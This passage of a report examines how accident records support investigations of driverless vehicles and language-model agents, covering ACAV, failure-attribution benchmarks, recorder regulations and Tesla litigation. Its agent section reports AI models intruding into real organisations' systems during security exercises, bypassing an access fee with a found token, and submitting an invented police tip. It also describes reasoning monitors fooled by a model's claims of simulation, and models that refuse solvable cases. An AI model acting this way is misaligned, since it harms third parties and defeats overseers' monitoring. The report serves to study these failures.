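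Carl Macrae, an authority on accident investigation, was the lead investigator in all three main exercises (Winfield 2024, *New paper*). He had also co-written the 2020 protocol and the paper that introduced the fictional accident involving Rose. He therefore already knew the care-robot scenario, even if the organisers changed the details, which makes that exercise a weaker blind test.

The investigators' comments may be the most useful result. After the exoskeleton exercise, they said the log was hard to understand and they wanted a tool to plot or play back the data. They would have preferred to read the log before the interviews so they could ask more precise questions. But they warned that starting with it was risky, because logs are persuasive and record only part of what happened.

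### A program that looks for causes in driving logs

*ACAV* (Sun, Poskitt and colleagues, 2024) tested a program that analyses recordings of simulated crashes. The tests used Apollo, driving software from the Chinese company Baidu. Apollo's modules exchange messages about the map, the vehicle's position, detected objects, predictions and plans.

ACAV first puts these messages on a common timeline. It divides the recording into frames of 0.08 seconds and places each module's message at the start of its frame. If a module sent nothing during a frame, ACAV repeats the module's previous message.

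ACAV then removes irrelevant parts of the recording. It summarises each frame in three lists, covering the map, the surrounding road users and the car's plan. It splits the recording into segments wherever the plan changes, or wherever the map and the road users change together. It discards a segment if more than 80% of its frames show no junction, crossing, stop sign or relevant road user.

On average, this removed 62% of the frames before the crash and kept 94% of the frames that the team's rules classed as safety-critical. Saving only the last four seconds would have kept 72% of the critical frames, and saving the last 16 seconds would have kept 91%. Crash recorders with a short fixed window have the same problem.

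ACAV next checks the remaining frames against rules based on California's driver handbook and traffic laws. One rule flags any decision to overtake at a junction or on a crossing. For each flagged frame, ACAV draws a graph with time on one axis and distance along the car's path on the other. The car's plan is a curve, and another road user is a block covering the times and places where they are in the way. ACAV draws one block from the car's prediction and another from the road user's actual movements, taken from later in the recording. It then checks five possible causes.

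| What ACAV finds | Cause it reports | Times found in 110 crashes |
|---|---|---|
| The car had marked the road user as one to ignore | Wrong priority prediction | 26 |
| The plan avoids the predicted block but crosses the real one | Wrong trajectory prediction | 51 |
| The plan crosses a block because of a risky decision, such as overtaking | Wrong behavioural planning | 17 |
| The decision was reasonable, but the planned speed leads into a block | Wrong motion planning | 67 |
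| The plan was safe, but the car did not follow it | Vehicle out of control | 103 |

In the shuttle accident, the shuttle predicted that the cyclist would stop, so the real block would be in the shuttle's path but the predicted block would not. ACAV would therefore report a wrong trajectory prediction.

ACAV found at least one causal event in 103 of the 110 crashes (93.64%). The other seven were minor scrapes. The success rate is less impressive than it sounds because all the crashes took place in simulated rain or snow, and ACAV reported a loss of control in all 103. The team checked the reported causes by replaying the crashes but had no independent list of correct causes to compare them with.

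In a second test, Sun and colleagues put eight known faults into Apollo, one at a time, and collected 1,206 crashes. They counted the causal event that lasted much longer than the others as ACAV's main finding. This finding was correct for 96.44% of the crashes from prediction faults and 85.73% of those from planning faults. In 105 of the 142 crashes where ACAV missed the inserted fault, it found related events. For example, a fault that made the car overtake too readily could also make it skid.

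Real faults may be harder to find than inserted ones. One inserted fault made the car ignore every road user it detected, and another made it overtake anything nearby. The shuttle's forecast was wrong for only 1.8 seconds before the shuttle braked, and such a brief error might not outlast the other events in the recording. ACAV also has no category for perception errors. At Tempe it would probably have reported a wrong trajectory prediction without identifying the changing labels as the cause.

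ACAV depends on the messages between modules, and an event data recorder contains no predictions or plans for it to compare. In a trial with Autoware, another driving system, the messages had no fields for behavioural decisions or the priority of road users, so the team filled in default values. ACAV could still identify wrong trajectory predictions, bad speed plans and loss of control, but not the two causes that depended on the missing fields.

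### Can a reader with the full log find the faulty step?

Researchers have run larger tests on groups of language-model agents that divide a task among themselves. Failed runs are easy to produce, and the logs are mostly text, so another language model can be used to investigate the failures.

*Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduced the Who&When benchmark, which contains 184 failures from 127 such systems. For each failure, the investigator has to identify the responsible agent and the decisive step, which is the earliest mistake whose correction would have led to success. The best methods identified the right agent in 53.5% of cases and the right step in only 14.2%. When the model GPT-4o was given the whole log at once, it found the decisive step in the shorter logs less often than random guessing, which would have been right 19% of the time.

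People also found the task hard. Three experts spent 84 hours labelling the failures, about 27 minutes per failure, and were unsure of 15% to 30% of their own labels. They settled the doubtful cases by discussion, so the benchmark's answers partly reflect their judgement.

Some of the poor results were due to the model reading the logs rather than the logs themselves. *Adaptive Influence Graphs for Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reports that a newer model, Claude Opus 5, found the right step in 42% of the benchmark's automatically generated systems when it read the log one step at a time, compared with 15% for GPT-4o using the same approach. Presenting the log as a graph of influences raised Claude Opus 5's score to 55%. On the benchmark's hand-built system, whose logs are often much longer, the graph method found only 29% of the right steps.

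The logs were also incomplete. They recorded each agent's output but not its full input, so a reader often could not tell whether an agent had reasoned badly or had never received the information it needed. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) judged in *Seeing the Whole Elephant* that developers could not reliably attribute at least 21% of the Who&When failures from such logs. They collected 220 new failures with fuller records, then removed parts of the records and gave each version to the same method.

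| What the investigating model could read | Right component | Right step |
|---|---|---|
| Full record | 66% | 30% |
| Inputs and outputs, without the description of the task and system | 57% | 23% |
| Outputs and the description, without the inputs | 56% | 19% |
| Outputs only | 54% | 17% |

This comparison is controlled because the same model investigated the same failures and only the record changed. The full record nearly doubled the share of decisive steps it found, but it still missed 70% of them. Letting it rerun parts of the failed task raised the share found only to 33%. In one system, the model found 52% of the decisive steps that came late in a run but 8% of those that came early, probably because an early planning mistake may have no visible effect until much later.

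Researchers also disagree about what counts as the right step. Suppose one agent invents a fact and a second agent, assigned to check facts, misses it. Under the Who&When definition, the first agent is responsible. Chen and colleagues would choose the checker, because the run could still have been saved until the checker missed the error. Real runs often contain many mistakes. *CatchBench* (2026) describes a collection of 148 runs in which people marked 841 errors, nearly six per run.

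Inserting a single known error avoids this problem but creates another. *ReCast* (2026) describes Who&When Pro, a successor with 12,326 failed runs, whose developers put an error into a successful run and kept the result only if the run then failed. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) found that the inserted errors were easy to spot for the wrong reasons. In the two systems that recorded reasoning, a simple classifier that read each step's reasoning separately picked the faulty step in 95% to 100% of runs. In one of these systems, no recorded reasoning followed the error, so choosing the last step with any reasoning was correct 99.7% of the time. A high score on such runs would be weak evidence that a method can find natural errors.

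### When the record cannot settle the question

A test of records should also include cases where the right finding is that the evidence is insufficient. For *TelemetrySuffBench*, Zhu and Pu (2026) built artificial runs in which one component selected the wrong record, a later component updated that record, and a final check detected the mistake. They showed five language models the logs of these runs with different parts removed.

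The models found the original error in 34% to 97% of the faulty runs when given the full log. With only the fields that fit OpenTelemetry, a common monitoring standard, they almost always detected that a run had failed but found the original error at most 0.5% of the time. They usually attributed the failure to the later update, where the damage became visible.

When the researchers removed only the content of the decisions, all five models scored zero. The design partly guaranteed a low score, because Zhu and Pu had made pairs of runs that differed only in where the wrong selection occurred. Without that content, the two logs in each pair were identical, so no reader could have been right about more than half of the runs. But the models also scored zero without the content on natural failures from Chen and colleagues' collection, compared with 10% to 24% with it.

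More data did not always help. Four of the five models did as well or better when the researchers removed the details of tool use and state changes. Those details may have drawn attention to later events.

Zhu and Pu also gave the models identical logs from runs with different origins and told them to answer "insufficient evidence" if the log did not identify one. Two models named a single origin every time, GPT-5.5 did so in 87.5% of cases, and Claude Opus 5 did so in 12.5%. An automated investigator working from a poor record may therefore give a confident answer that the evidence can't support. Asking the models to rule out rival explanations first reduced the rate to 39% for GPT-5.5 and zero for Claude Opus 5, but the two worst models did not improve. This request can also make a model too cautious. With it, GPT-5.6 Sol declined to answer 34% of the solvable cases, up from 24%.

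### The comparison nobody has made

None of these experiments, and apparently no other published study, gave the same accident to separate teams of people, some with the system's internal state and some without it. Air France 447 offers a partial substitute, because investigators reached some conclusions before they had the flight recorders and could later check those conclusions against the recordings. But it was one accident, and the same organisation did both parts of the work.

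The controlled tests with language models are good evidence that the inputs and content of decisions help locate faults in software agents. They are weaker evidence about how much this information helps accident investigators, who can also interview people, test equipment and ask the manufacturer for documents. Those sources might make up for a missing record, as the paramedic's account could have done for Paul's exoskeleton. They might also make a good record more valuable by helping investigators interpret it.

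Researchers could test this by staging one accident, giving the witnesses' recorded testimony to many teams, and giving the log to only half of them. They could also give some teams a log with a false entry to measure how often it misled them. In *Role-Play as Responsible Robotics*, Webb, Dumitru and colleagues (2021) developed a cheap way to collect the testimony through online interviews in which volunteers play witnesses to the aftermath of Rose's accident.

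The main obstacle is the number of investigators needed. Each RoboTIPS exercise had one team. If half the teams without the log would find the cause, and 80% of those with it, a study would need about 39 teams in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level.

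## What changes when the system is a software agent?

Researchers can run controlled tests on language-model agents partly because an agent's log is mostly text, which they can copy, shorten and give to another reader. Investigators can do the same after a real incident. The text is also a large part of what determined the agent's actions.

Such an agent consists of a language model and the harness that connects it to its tools. The model receives a text and continues it, often with some reasoning and then a request to run a command, open a web page or use another tool. The harness carries out the request, adds the result to the text and sends the whole text back to the model. In the usual design the model keeps nothing between these rounds, so it can use information about an earlier event only if the text still contains it.

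### An agent's internal state

The five inputs to a decision have close counterparts in the shuttle and in an agent.

| Input | In the shuttle | In a language-model agent |
|---|---|---|
| Current input | Latest sensor data | Latest tool result or user's message |
| Memory | Tracks, counters and current plan | Conversation so far, retrieved documents, notes saved from earlier sessions |
| Parameters | The network's parameters | Model version |
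| Configuration | Map, maximum speed, braking thresholds | Standing instructions, available tools, sampling settings |
| Random draw | Chance in generating candidate paths | Chance in choosing each token |

A *transcript* is the stored text of a run: instructions, messages, documents, tool calls, results and, if the developer keeps it, the model's reasoning. The transcript covers most of the items in the table if it is stored with the model version and the sampling settings, which control how often the model picks a token other than the highest-scoring one. The version and settings take up a few bytes.

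Few vehicles produce a record as complete as a software agent's. A vehicle's recorder has to sample and compress large amounts of sensor data, but an agent's input is usually text already, so the harness can store exactly what the model received. Engineers who still have the model can recompute its activations from that text, though rounding differences affect any rerun.

Transcripts are also small. One of the runs described below had 1,881 actions. If each added 8,000 characters, the whole transcript would take about 15 megabytes, as much data as one uncompressed camera on the shuttle produces in less than a tenth of a second. The harness resends the earlier text to the model in every round, but it needs to store that text only once.

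Long runs are harder to record properly. When the text exceeds the model's context limit, many harnesses replace the older parts with a summary, a step called compaction. Later decisions depend on the summary, so the record has to include it as well as the original text.

### What server logs leave out

An agent's outward trace consists of network logs (which machine contacted which address, and when), records of changed files, and logs on the servers it used. These records often belong to someone other than the agent's developer, as the camera in the shuttle accident belonged to a shop.

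In July 2026, an AI model made by Anthropic submitted an invented tip about an unsolved murder through a Philadelphia police website. The police later found the submission in the site's records, marked as spam, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). Those records could show what the message said, but a hoaxer or a mistaken witness could have sent the same message.

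Anthropic's records showed that the company had instructed the model, Claude Haiku 4.5, to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. The instructions ruled out logging in, making purchases and several other actions, but not submitting forms, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026). Anthropic concluded that the model had apparently been producing example content and was not trying to mislead anyone.

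Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), the October report that disclosed this case, also describes models working around restrictions to reach data behind a token or a fee. In one case, a state agency charged for access to its database, and a model avoided the fee by using a token it had found through the agency's public dashboard. A request with a valid token may look normal in a server's log.

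More serious incidents happened during security exercises in which Anthropic asked models to break into a fictional target and retrieve a hidden piece of data. Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left them connected, and they gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) gave a first account in July. In September, Anthropic published a longer analysis, *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, which added a fourth incident.

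Claude Mythos 5 repeatedly described the real internet as a simulation, while Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed it was part of the exercise. The affected organisation's logs would show an intrusion in either case. The difference matters for prevention, because Opus 4.7 went ahead much less often when researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, whereas adding signs that the surroundings were real hardly changed Mythos 5's behaviour.

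| Question about an intrusion | Server and network logs | Transcript |
|---|---|---|
| When did it happen? | Yes | Yes, if the harness stored times |
| What did the intruder copy or change? | Often | As far as the tool results show it |
| Was the intruder an AI model? | Rarely | Yes |
| What were its instructions? | No | Yes |
| Did it treat the target as real? | No | Only as far as its written reasoning is faithful |
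| Would clearer evidence have stopped it? | No | Only with reruns of the model |

### The same transcripts, read twice

Anthropic's July report attributed the incidents mainly to the models' false belief that everything they could reach was part of the exercise. Because the models had reason to believe this, the company judged the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. About six weeks later, it withdrew much of that explanation, writing that it should not have made such strong claims about the models' beliefs based only on the models' own statements.

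The new conclusion was that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real. To test this for Mythos 5, researchers showed separate copies of the model each tool result from the run in isolation and asked whether it came from a real or a simulated system. The copies classified 79% of the results as signs of a real system. During the run, the model's reasoning clearly treated the results as real in about 1% of cases, treated them as simulated in 72%, and did not address the question in the rest.

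Some of this gap may exist because the researchers asked the copies a direct question that nobody had asked during the run, but that cannot explain all of it. If the percentages cover the same results, at least 51% of those results looked real in isolation and simulated in context (79 + 72 − 100).

The researchers also ran a counterfactual test in which they edited the transcript just before Mythos 5 committed to publishing a malicious software package, then let the model continue from there. When they added signs of a real system, the share of reruns in which the model wrote that its target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but the share in which it took actions outside the exercise stayed at about 45%. If a false belief had fully explained the actions, they should have become rarer too.

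However, the July explanation was partly right. When the researchers inserted a line that clearly identified the target as a live machine on the public internet, the model never continued the upload by its original route, though in 22% of reruns it looked for a simulated way to do it.

Reruns also changed the assessment of an internal research model that had stopped its attack after recognising a real company's name. Anthropic took some encouragement from this in July. Researchers later reran the model from that point for up to ten actions, and it backed off in only 5.5% of reruns. The original transcript accurately recorded one random outcome but could not show how unusual it was. In the other reruns, the model might still have stopped after more actions. If it had an independent 5.5% chance of stopping in every ten actions, its chance of stopping within 100 actions would be 43% (1 − 0.945¹⁰).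 If its decisions depended strongly on earlier ones, it might never have stopped.

Compaction changed the models' answers as well. The researchers paused the Mythos 5 transcript at many points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. It acknowledged this in up to 88% of answers early in the run and in almost none before the second compaction. Just after that compaction, the figure rose to about 40%. An investigator with the original messages but not the summaries could not have reproduced that jump.

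These experiments have weaknesses. Other language models classified most of the answers, and Anthropic could not check all of them by hand. In the longer reruns, a model simulated the tool results, which may have differed from what real systems would have returned. Each rerun began partway through, so the earlier text may have already set the model's course.

Anthropic was also investigating its own products. It published the Mythos 5 transcript, which lets outsiders check its reading of that run. It has agreed to let METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, investigate independently, with access to transcripts and staff. In a separate case, the first account came from the UK AI Security Institute, a government organisation that tested Mythos 5 with internet access deliberately switched on. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026),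 the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs.

### Records that nobody had read

Anthropic had transcripts of all four incidents from its security exercises long before it knew about them. It began looking on 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar incident, and by the next day had found the three in its July report, which dated back as far as April. It found the fourth, from January, in August. The first two affected organisations it reached had not noticed anything, so the server logs had gone unread too.

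The false murder tip took a similar time to discover. The model submitted it on 18 July, and Anthropic found it on 28 September, 72 days later, according to a TechCrunch report that Bot Mutiny cites. The police learned of it in October and called the delay unacceptable.

Transcripts are difficult to search because there are so many. Anthropic's July review covered 141,006 runs but missed another set of runs with internet access, which included the January incident. The company then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. An automated scan for signs of internet access picked out 9.2 million of them. Claude reviewed those and found the four known incidents again, but no others of similar or greater severity. Experts needed 27 minutes per failure for the Who&When benchmark. At that rate, people would have taken more than four million hours to read the 9.2 million transcripts.

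Storage was a much smaller obstacle. Even if they averaged one megabyte each, 481 million transcripts would take up 481 terabytes, as much data as a shuttle with one camera and four lidars would produce in about 195 hours of driving.

Automated review can miss an incident, however. When Anthropic ran new monitors on the old transcripts, those designed to check a model's reasoning after a run missed the Mythos 5 incident. They accepted the model's statements that its surroundings were simulated and concluded that it was doing no real harm. Anthropic's live monitors, which can block an action as it happens, reliably caught the behaviour in the same tests.

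### Recording why an action was allowed

A transcript shows what an agent proposed to do, but not necessarily which rule let it go ahead. Some designers therefore put a gate between the agent and its tools, and record each of the gate's decisions.

*Faramesh* (Fatmi, 2026) describes a gate of this kind developed at Faramesh Labs, where Fatmi works. The gate first converts each request into a standard form, so that requests that differ only in field order produce the same hash. It then checks the request against the current policy and the state of the system, and permits it, denies it or defers it to a person. The tool accepts a request only with a signed permit tied to that hash.

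The record links the action to the policy version, the system state, the decision and the time, and includes the hash of the previous record. In Fatmi's example, an agent asks to send an email and version 12 of the policy defers the request. Repeating the check with the same action, policy and state gives the same result, while repeating it with a stricter policy gives a denial. Investigators could repeat a check with a new rule to find out whether the rule would have blocked an action that caused harm.

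If such a gate had enforced the written instructions in the Philadelphia case, it would presumably have let the form through, and its record would have identified the policy version that lacked a rule about forms. The record would not have shown why the model invented a tip, because the agent's reasoning is outside Faramesh's scope by design.

The example record also contains only a hash of the system state. An investigator can use the hash to confirm that a saved copy of the state is genuine, but cannot recover the state if nobody saved a copy.

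In Fatmi's tests on one computer, checking and recording a request took a median of 2.2 milliseconds, which is negligible for most software agents. The evidence that nothing can bypass the gate is less clear. None of 10,000 direct calls to a tool succeeded, yet the paper reports a "coverage" of 0.9993 in normal operation, which by its own definition means that about seven in every 10,000 attempts ran without a valid permit. Fatmi attributes the gap to deliberately injected faults and malformed requests, but the gate should prevent any request from running without a permit.

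Designers of a gate that rules on one request at a time have no reason to make it record the agent's other options. *Brain API* proposes a controller that receives a goal, compares several ways to achieve it and records the choice. In its running example, the goal is a regulatory report on a dataset. The candidates include a US-hosted service, a cheaper cloud model and a job on the organisation's own computers, and rules on cost and data location exclude some. The record contains the goal, the policy versions, the circumstances at the time, every candidate, and the reasons for rejecting those not chosen.

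This record contained the answers to six audit questions, compared with two for an admission log, but the author chose the questions, and a record designed around rejected alternatives will naturally do well on questions about them. A more independent test compared the controller's verdicts with those published in an outside library of policies, and they matched in all 42 cases the author could encode. But the controller's rule language could express only 28 of the library's 49 policies. The paper also did not evaluate how the controller ranks permitted candidates, so an investigator who wanted to know why it preferred one permitted option to another would be relying on an untested part of the record.

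Permission can also go out of date. *Runtime Control for AI Agents* (Bhadane, Yerramsetti and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an AI agent that may approve insurance claims below $5,000 without senior review. It approves one for $4,800, but before the payment goes out, a new estimate raises the loss to $7,200. A log of approvals and payments would show a valid approval followed by a payment, but not the new estimate.

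Their design keeps an event ledger, a log whose entries can be added to but never changed. It stores each approval with every fact and rule version the approval relied on, and the controller can rebuild the state of the case at any moment by going through the events in order. When the new estimate arrives, the controller marks the approval as out of date and sends the claim for senior review.

The ledger also separates facts from summaries. In another example, a document reader finds three exceptions to the underwriting guidelines, and an agent describes them as "one material issue". If the record contained only that phrase, nobody could discover that it was wrong. Compacting an ordinary transcript creates the same risk if the harness discards the original text.

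Bhadane and colleagues tested the design on 42 scripted cases. It identified 15 approvals that later events had invalidated, stopped 14 of the resulting actions and arranged compensation for one that had already taken effect. The comparison system was built never to recheck approvals, so the test shows that the design works as specified but not that it outperforms other ways of rechecking.

They acknowledge that no controller can intervene in an action that bypasses it. This limit would have mattered in Anthropic's security exercises, because neither the company nor its partner knew that the machines could reach the internet. A gate that covered only the tools they knew about might have missed that traffic. Network logs kept outside the agent could have recorded it, and Anthropic acknowledged in July that it and its partner could have reviewed such logs more thoroughly.

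## What do current rules require, and who controls the records?

Anthropic decided for itself which records of its agents to keep and which to publish. Carmakers have less freedom because several rules require vehicles to record certain data. The rules in force mostly cover mode flags and vehicle signals, and leave manufacturers in control of nearly all other data.

### Rules for crash recorders

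In the United States, Part 563 regulates event data recorders. According to NHTSA, it applies to recorders that manufacturers choose to fit in cars and other light vehicles with a maximum loaded weight of up to 3,855 kg. A heavier driverless shuttle would be outside the rule. The campaign group Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety cited an estimate to the agency that over 99% of vehicles already have a recorder.

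A recorder must save its data when an airbag or similar device fires, or when the vehicle's speed changes by at least 8 km/h within 150 milliseconds. Suppose the shuttle weighs 3,000 kg with its passengers, and the cyclist and bicycle weigh 90 kg. Hitting them at 5 metres per second would slow the shuttle by about 0.15 metres per second (5 × 90 divided by 3,090), or 0.5 km/h, so the rule would not require the recorder to save its data.

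In 2024, NHTSA increased the required recording from five seconds of data to 20, with an original deadline of September 2027. Manufacturers asked for more time, and NHTSA estimated the delay would save them between $36 million and $90 million. Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety objected that longer recordings needed only minor software work and a little more memory. The group was probably right about memory, since each signal goes from about 10 stored readings to 200. But suppliers said recorders might need larger capacitors for reserve power, which could mean redesigning the circuit board and its housing.

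The manufacturers' association, Auto Innovators, warned that the original date might have led companies to disable their vehicles' recorders. This would have been legal because Part 563 applies only to vehicles that have a recorder.

UN Regulation 160 sets similar requirements for the countries that apply it, and the European Union makes the recorder compulsory in new cars. The text on EUR-Lex excludes the vehicle identification number, the location, information about the driver, and the date and time of the event. These exclusions protect privacy, but they also mean an investigator who finds two stored events needs other evidence to tell which was the crash.

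The regulation only requires manufacturers to record signals that the car can already measure in the specified format, so they do not have to add sensors. In 2026, a UN working group discussed adding data from driver-assistance and driver-monitoring systems, according to GlobalAutoRegs (2026), a website that tracks vehicle rule-making.

### Rules for automated driving

UN Regulation 157 covers cars that can drive themselves in a motorway lane while the driver remains available to take over. It requires a data storage system for automated driving (DSSAD), which logs events such as activation, requests for the driver to take over, emergency manoeuvres and serious failures. Each entry has a time, a reason where one applies, and a link to the software version. The record can show that a fault triggered a takeover request, but not what the system had detected on the road.

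The newer UN Regulation 185 covers automated driving more generally and requires a fuller record. GlobalAutoRegs' *DSSAD guidance document* summarises the recommended contents: time-stamped events and a continuous series of data, including the vehicle's motion and sensor information, around triggers such as collisions. *Preparing for UN ADS regulation*, from the British transport research company TRL, explains that regulators can use this series to compare the system's behaviour with what they expected of it.

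The working group also agreed to require camera images from 7 seconds before the trigger to 7 seconds after it, according to GlobalAutoRegs. In the shuttle accident, this period would include the moment the cyclist came into view. At Tempe, it would have covered all 5.6 seconds during which Uber's software tracked the pedestrian. It would have ended too early in San Francisco, where the Cruise car came to its final stop nearly nine seconds after hitting the woman.

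Images alone would not reveal the shuttle's wrong forecast. GlobalAutoRegs' *DSSAD* (2026) records that the European Commission, Germany, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom proposed wording on "detected objects" in February 2026. A list of detected objects would not include the forecast either.

It is also difficult to choose what should trigger a recording. GlobalAutoRegs' *Time-series data-recording triggers for heavy vehicles* (2026) summarises an objection from two industry associations, OICA and CLEPA, that a heavy vehicle's last stop, sudden braking and the activation of a safety system are unreliable signs of a crash. Braking would trigger recordings too often for a vehicle to store several months of them. The associations prefer a detected collision combined with another trigger, such as the system that fires the airbags. That would save storage space, but investigators could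 have no record of a near miss or of a collision that the vehicle failed to detect.

Regulation 185 is not yet in force. The UN's vehicle regulation forum adopted the text in June 2026, and under a treaty notice that the United Nations (2026) issued on 30 July, countries have six months to object. If no more than a fifth of them do, the regulation takes effect at the end of January 2027. When the text was adopted, UN News (2026) reported that it would take effect in about a month.

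The United States does not belong to the agreement behind that regulation, but it does belong to a separate one under which the UN forum has produced a parallel text, Global Technical Regulation No. 26. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes the parallel text's central requirement as a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that a vehicle is safe enough to sell. In January, the US representative announced a plan to publish the draft for public comment, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026). US manufacturers will not have to follow the text unless NHTSA writes its requirements into American rules.

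In comments on Part 563, a group from the engineering association IEEE asked NHTSA to keep the 2027 deadline and add IEEE 1616.1, a voluntary DSSAD standard for distinguishing human from machine driving. In its final rule, NHTSA went ahead with the delay and did not add a DSSAD requirement.

China's compulsory standard for recording automated driving, GB 44497-2024, took effect on 1 January 2026. It goes beyond an ordinary crash recorder by covering the driving system's operation and the vehicle's surroundings as well as the vehicle's motion.

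The EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to automatically log events that help to identify risks and monitor how the system works, and providers must keep the logs for at least six months. For most systems, the Act does not specify which data to record or how often. An amendment in force since July 2026 postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for systems used in listed areas such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into certain regulated products. The logging duties do not apply directly to driverless cars, which the Act leaves to EU vehicle law.

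| Rule | What it records | Time span and rate | Trigger | Retention | Internal state? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Part 563 | Vehicle signals | 5 seconds, 2 readings a second; moving to 20 seconds, 10 a second | Sudden change in speed, or an airbag firing | Locked if an airbag fires | No |
| UN 160 | Vehicle signals, without date or location | Mostly 5 seconds, 2 readings a second | As in the US, or a pedestrian-protection device firing | Locked if an airbag or pedestrian-protection device fires | No |
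| UN 157 | Events, reasons and software version | One entry per event | Mode changes, takeover requests, failures, collisions | Oldest entries overwritten first | Mode and reasons only |
| UN 185 (not in force) | Events, vehicle motion, sensor information and images | Images for 7 seconds either side of the trigger | Events as they happen; continuous data around triggers such as collisions | Several months, according to industry comments | Partly |
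| EU AI Act (postponed) | Events relevant to risk and monitoring | Not specified for most systems | Left largely to the provider | At least six months | Depends on the provider |

### Reading the data

A manufacturer that fits an event data recorder in the United States must make sure a tool for reading it is commercially available. Police and independent experts can therefore read most recorders without the manufacturer's help. US law does not require an equivalent tool for a driving computer's logs, which may be in a proprietary format.

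Koopman said in Insurance Journal's *Digging Into Tesla's Liability in Crash Case* (2025) that a memory card inside a Tesla's main computer can hold data going back to the day of purchase, but that extracting the data is "super painful". After extracting a file, an investigator may still need the manufacturer to explain what each code means, as with the decision codes in the ethical black box.

To make access easier, the UN guidance in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* recommends that DSSAD data be retrievable through an interface that follows a publicly available standard, whether the data are in the vehicle or elsewhere. Drivers should also be able to see on the vehicle's display when the system was on, subject to data protection limits on the exact times.

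### Who can demand the records?

The powers of American investigators differ considerably.

| Investigator | How it can obtain data | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| NTSB | Subpoenas, and help from manufacturers that take part in the investigation | It can recommend changes but not order them |
| NHTSA | Compulsory crash reports, demands for information and subpoenas | It may withhold confidential details from the public |
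| Police | Search warrants and seizure of the vehicle | They may be unable to read the computer they have seized |
| Private litigants | Disclosure ordered by a court | They must sue first, and depend on the other side's search |

A 2015 federal law, the Driver Privacy Act, makes data in an event data recorder the property of the vehicle's owner or lessee. Other people generally need the owner's consent or a court order to access the data, except in federal safety investigations. The law does not extend this ownership to camera recordings or driving logs held by the manufacturer. A crash victim's family may therefore have to sue to obtain the records that best explain the vehicle's decision.

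### Teslas that stopped in freeway lanes

Two fatal crashes in October 2025 show how little outsiders can learn from a published report. *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes* (Popa, 2026) summarises an investigation by the electric-car news site Electrek, which matched the crashes to reports Tesla had filed with NHTSA.

On 6 October, a Tesla Model 3 stopped in the centre lane of a Florida freeway at about 9:25 p.m. A truck clipped it and pushed it into a second truck, killing the Tesla's driver. On 31 October, another Model 3 stopped on a freeway in Mesa, Arizona, just after 3 a.m. A pickup hit it from behind, and its driver also died. Both reports listed the car's speed as zero and a driver-assistance system as verified to be engaged.

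Tesla had the description of each crash, the software version and the entry on the system's intended operating area redacted as confidential business information. This left roughly a mode flag and a vehicle signal, which fit several explanations. The software might have stopped the car because it detected an obstacle that was not there, because the driver no longer responded to warnings, or because of a fault. The driver might also have stopped the car, since NHTSA's reporting order covers crashes in which the system was on at any time in the 30 seconds beforehand.

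These explanations require different remedies. If the software had detected a false obstacle, engineers would need to correct its perception. If it had stopped for an unresponsive driver, they might need to make the car pull onto the shoulder instead. A time-stamped reason like those Regulation 157 requires could distinguish the two, but that regulation does not cover driver-assistance systems. Video of the seven seconds before impact might not help if the car had stopped before then.

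NHTSA receives the full reports and can still investigate, but redaction prevents the public, independent researchers and other manufacturers from learning why the cars stopped. In November, *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) reported further cases with redacted federal records. A system can be engaged during a crash without having caused it, but readers of a redacted report have little basis for deciding whether it did.

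Popa also reports that the Dutch vehicle authority approved Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised) in April 2026 and kept its safety review confidential at the company's request. Outsiders therefore could not compare the system's behaviour in a crash with the evidence the regulator used to approve it.

### Benavides v. Tesla

On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S on Autopilot in Key Largo, Florida, when he dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. According to Insurance Journal (2026), the car went through an intersection at about 62 mph. It hit a parked vehicle and then two people standing nearby. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, aged 22, and seriously injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

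The car made an unusually detailed record. Electrek (2025), in an account strongly critical of Tesla, reports from the trial transcript that within about three minutes the car combined video, vehicle signals, crash recorder data and other streams into a single "snapshot" and sent it to the company. The car then marked its own copy for deletion. *Tesla said it didn't have key data in a fatal crash*, a Washington Post investigation by Thadani and Siddiqui, describes this as standard practice after a successful upload.

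About two months later, a Florida Highway Patrol investigator took the car's media computer and Autopilot computer to a Tesla service centre. A technician copied some data onto a memory stick but told the investigator the data were corrupted. The technician later said he had never switched on the Autopilot computer, which held the snapshot. Tesla withdrew that testimony after finding evidence that the computer had transmitted data during the visit.

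The police kept both computers, but this did not give them the snapshot. Switching on the Autopilot computer could also have destroyed evidence by starting a software update that overwrote the deleted file.

The victims' side began asking for the crash data in their lawsuit in May 2023. According to the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Sealed Order on Motion for Rule 37 Sanctions* (2025), Tesla said it searched its servers using two identifiers, one for the car's computer and one for the trip. Tesla said that when neither search found the snapshot, it concluded that the car had never sent it.

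In August 2024 the plaintiffs obtained the computers from the police, and that October they had the Autopilot computer's memory copied. A hacker known online as greentheonly found the deleted data within minutes, along with confirmation that Tesla had received the upload. The plaintiffs now had the snapshot, five and a half years after the crash. The court found that it had been on Tesla's servers all along.

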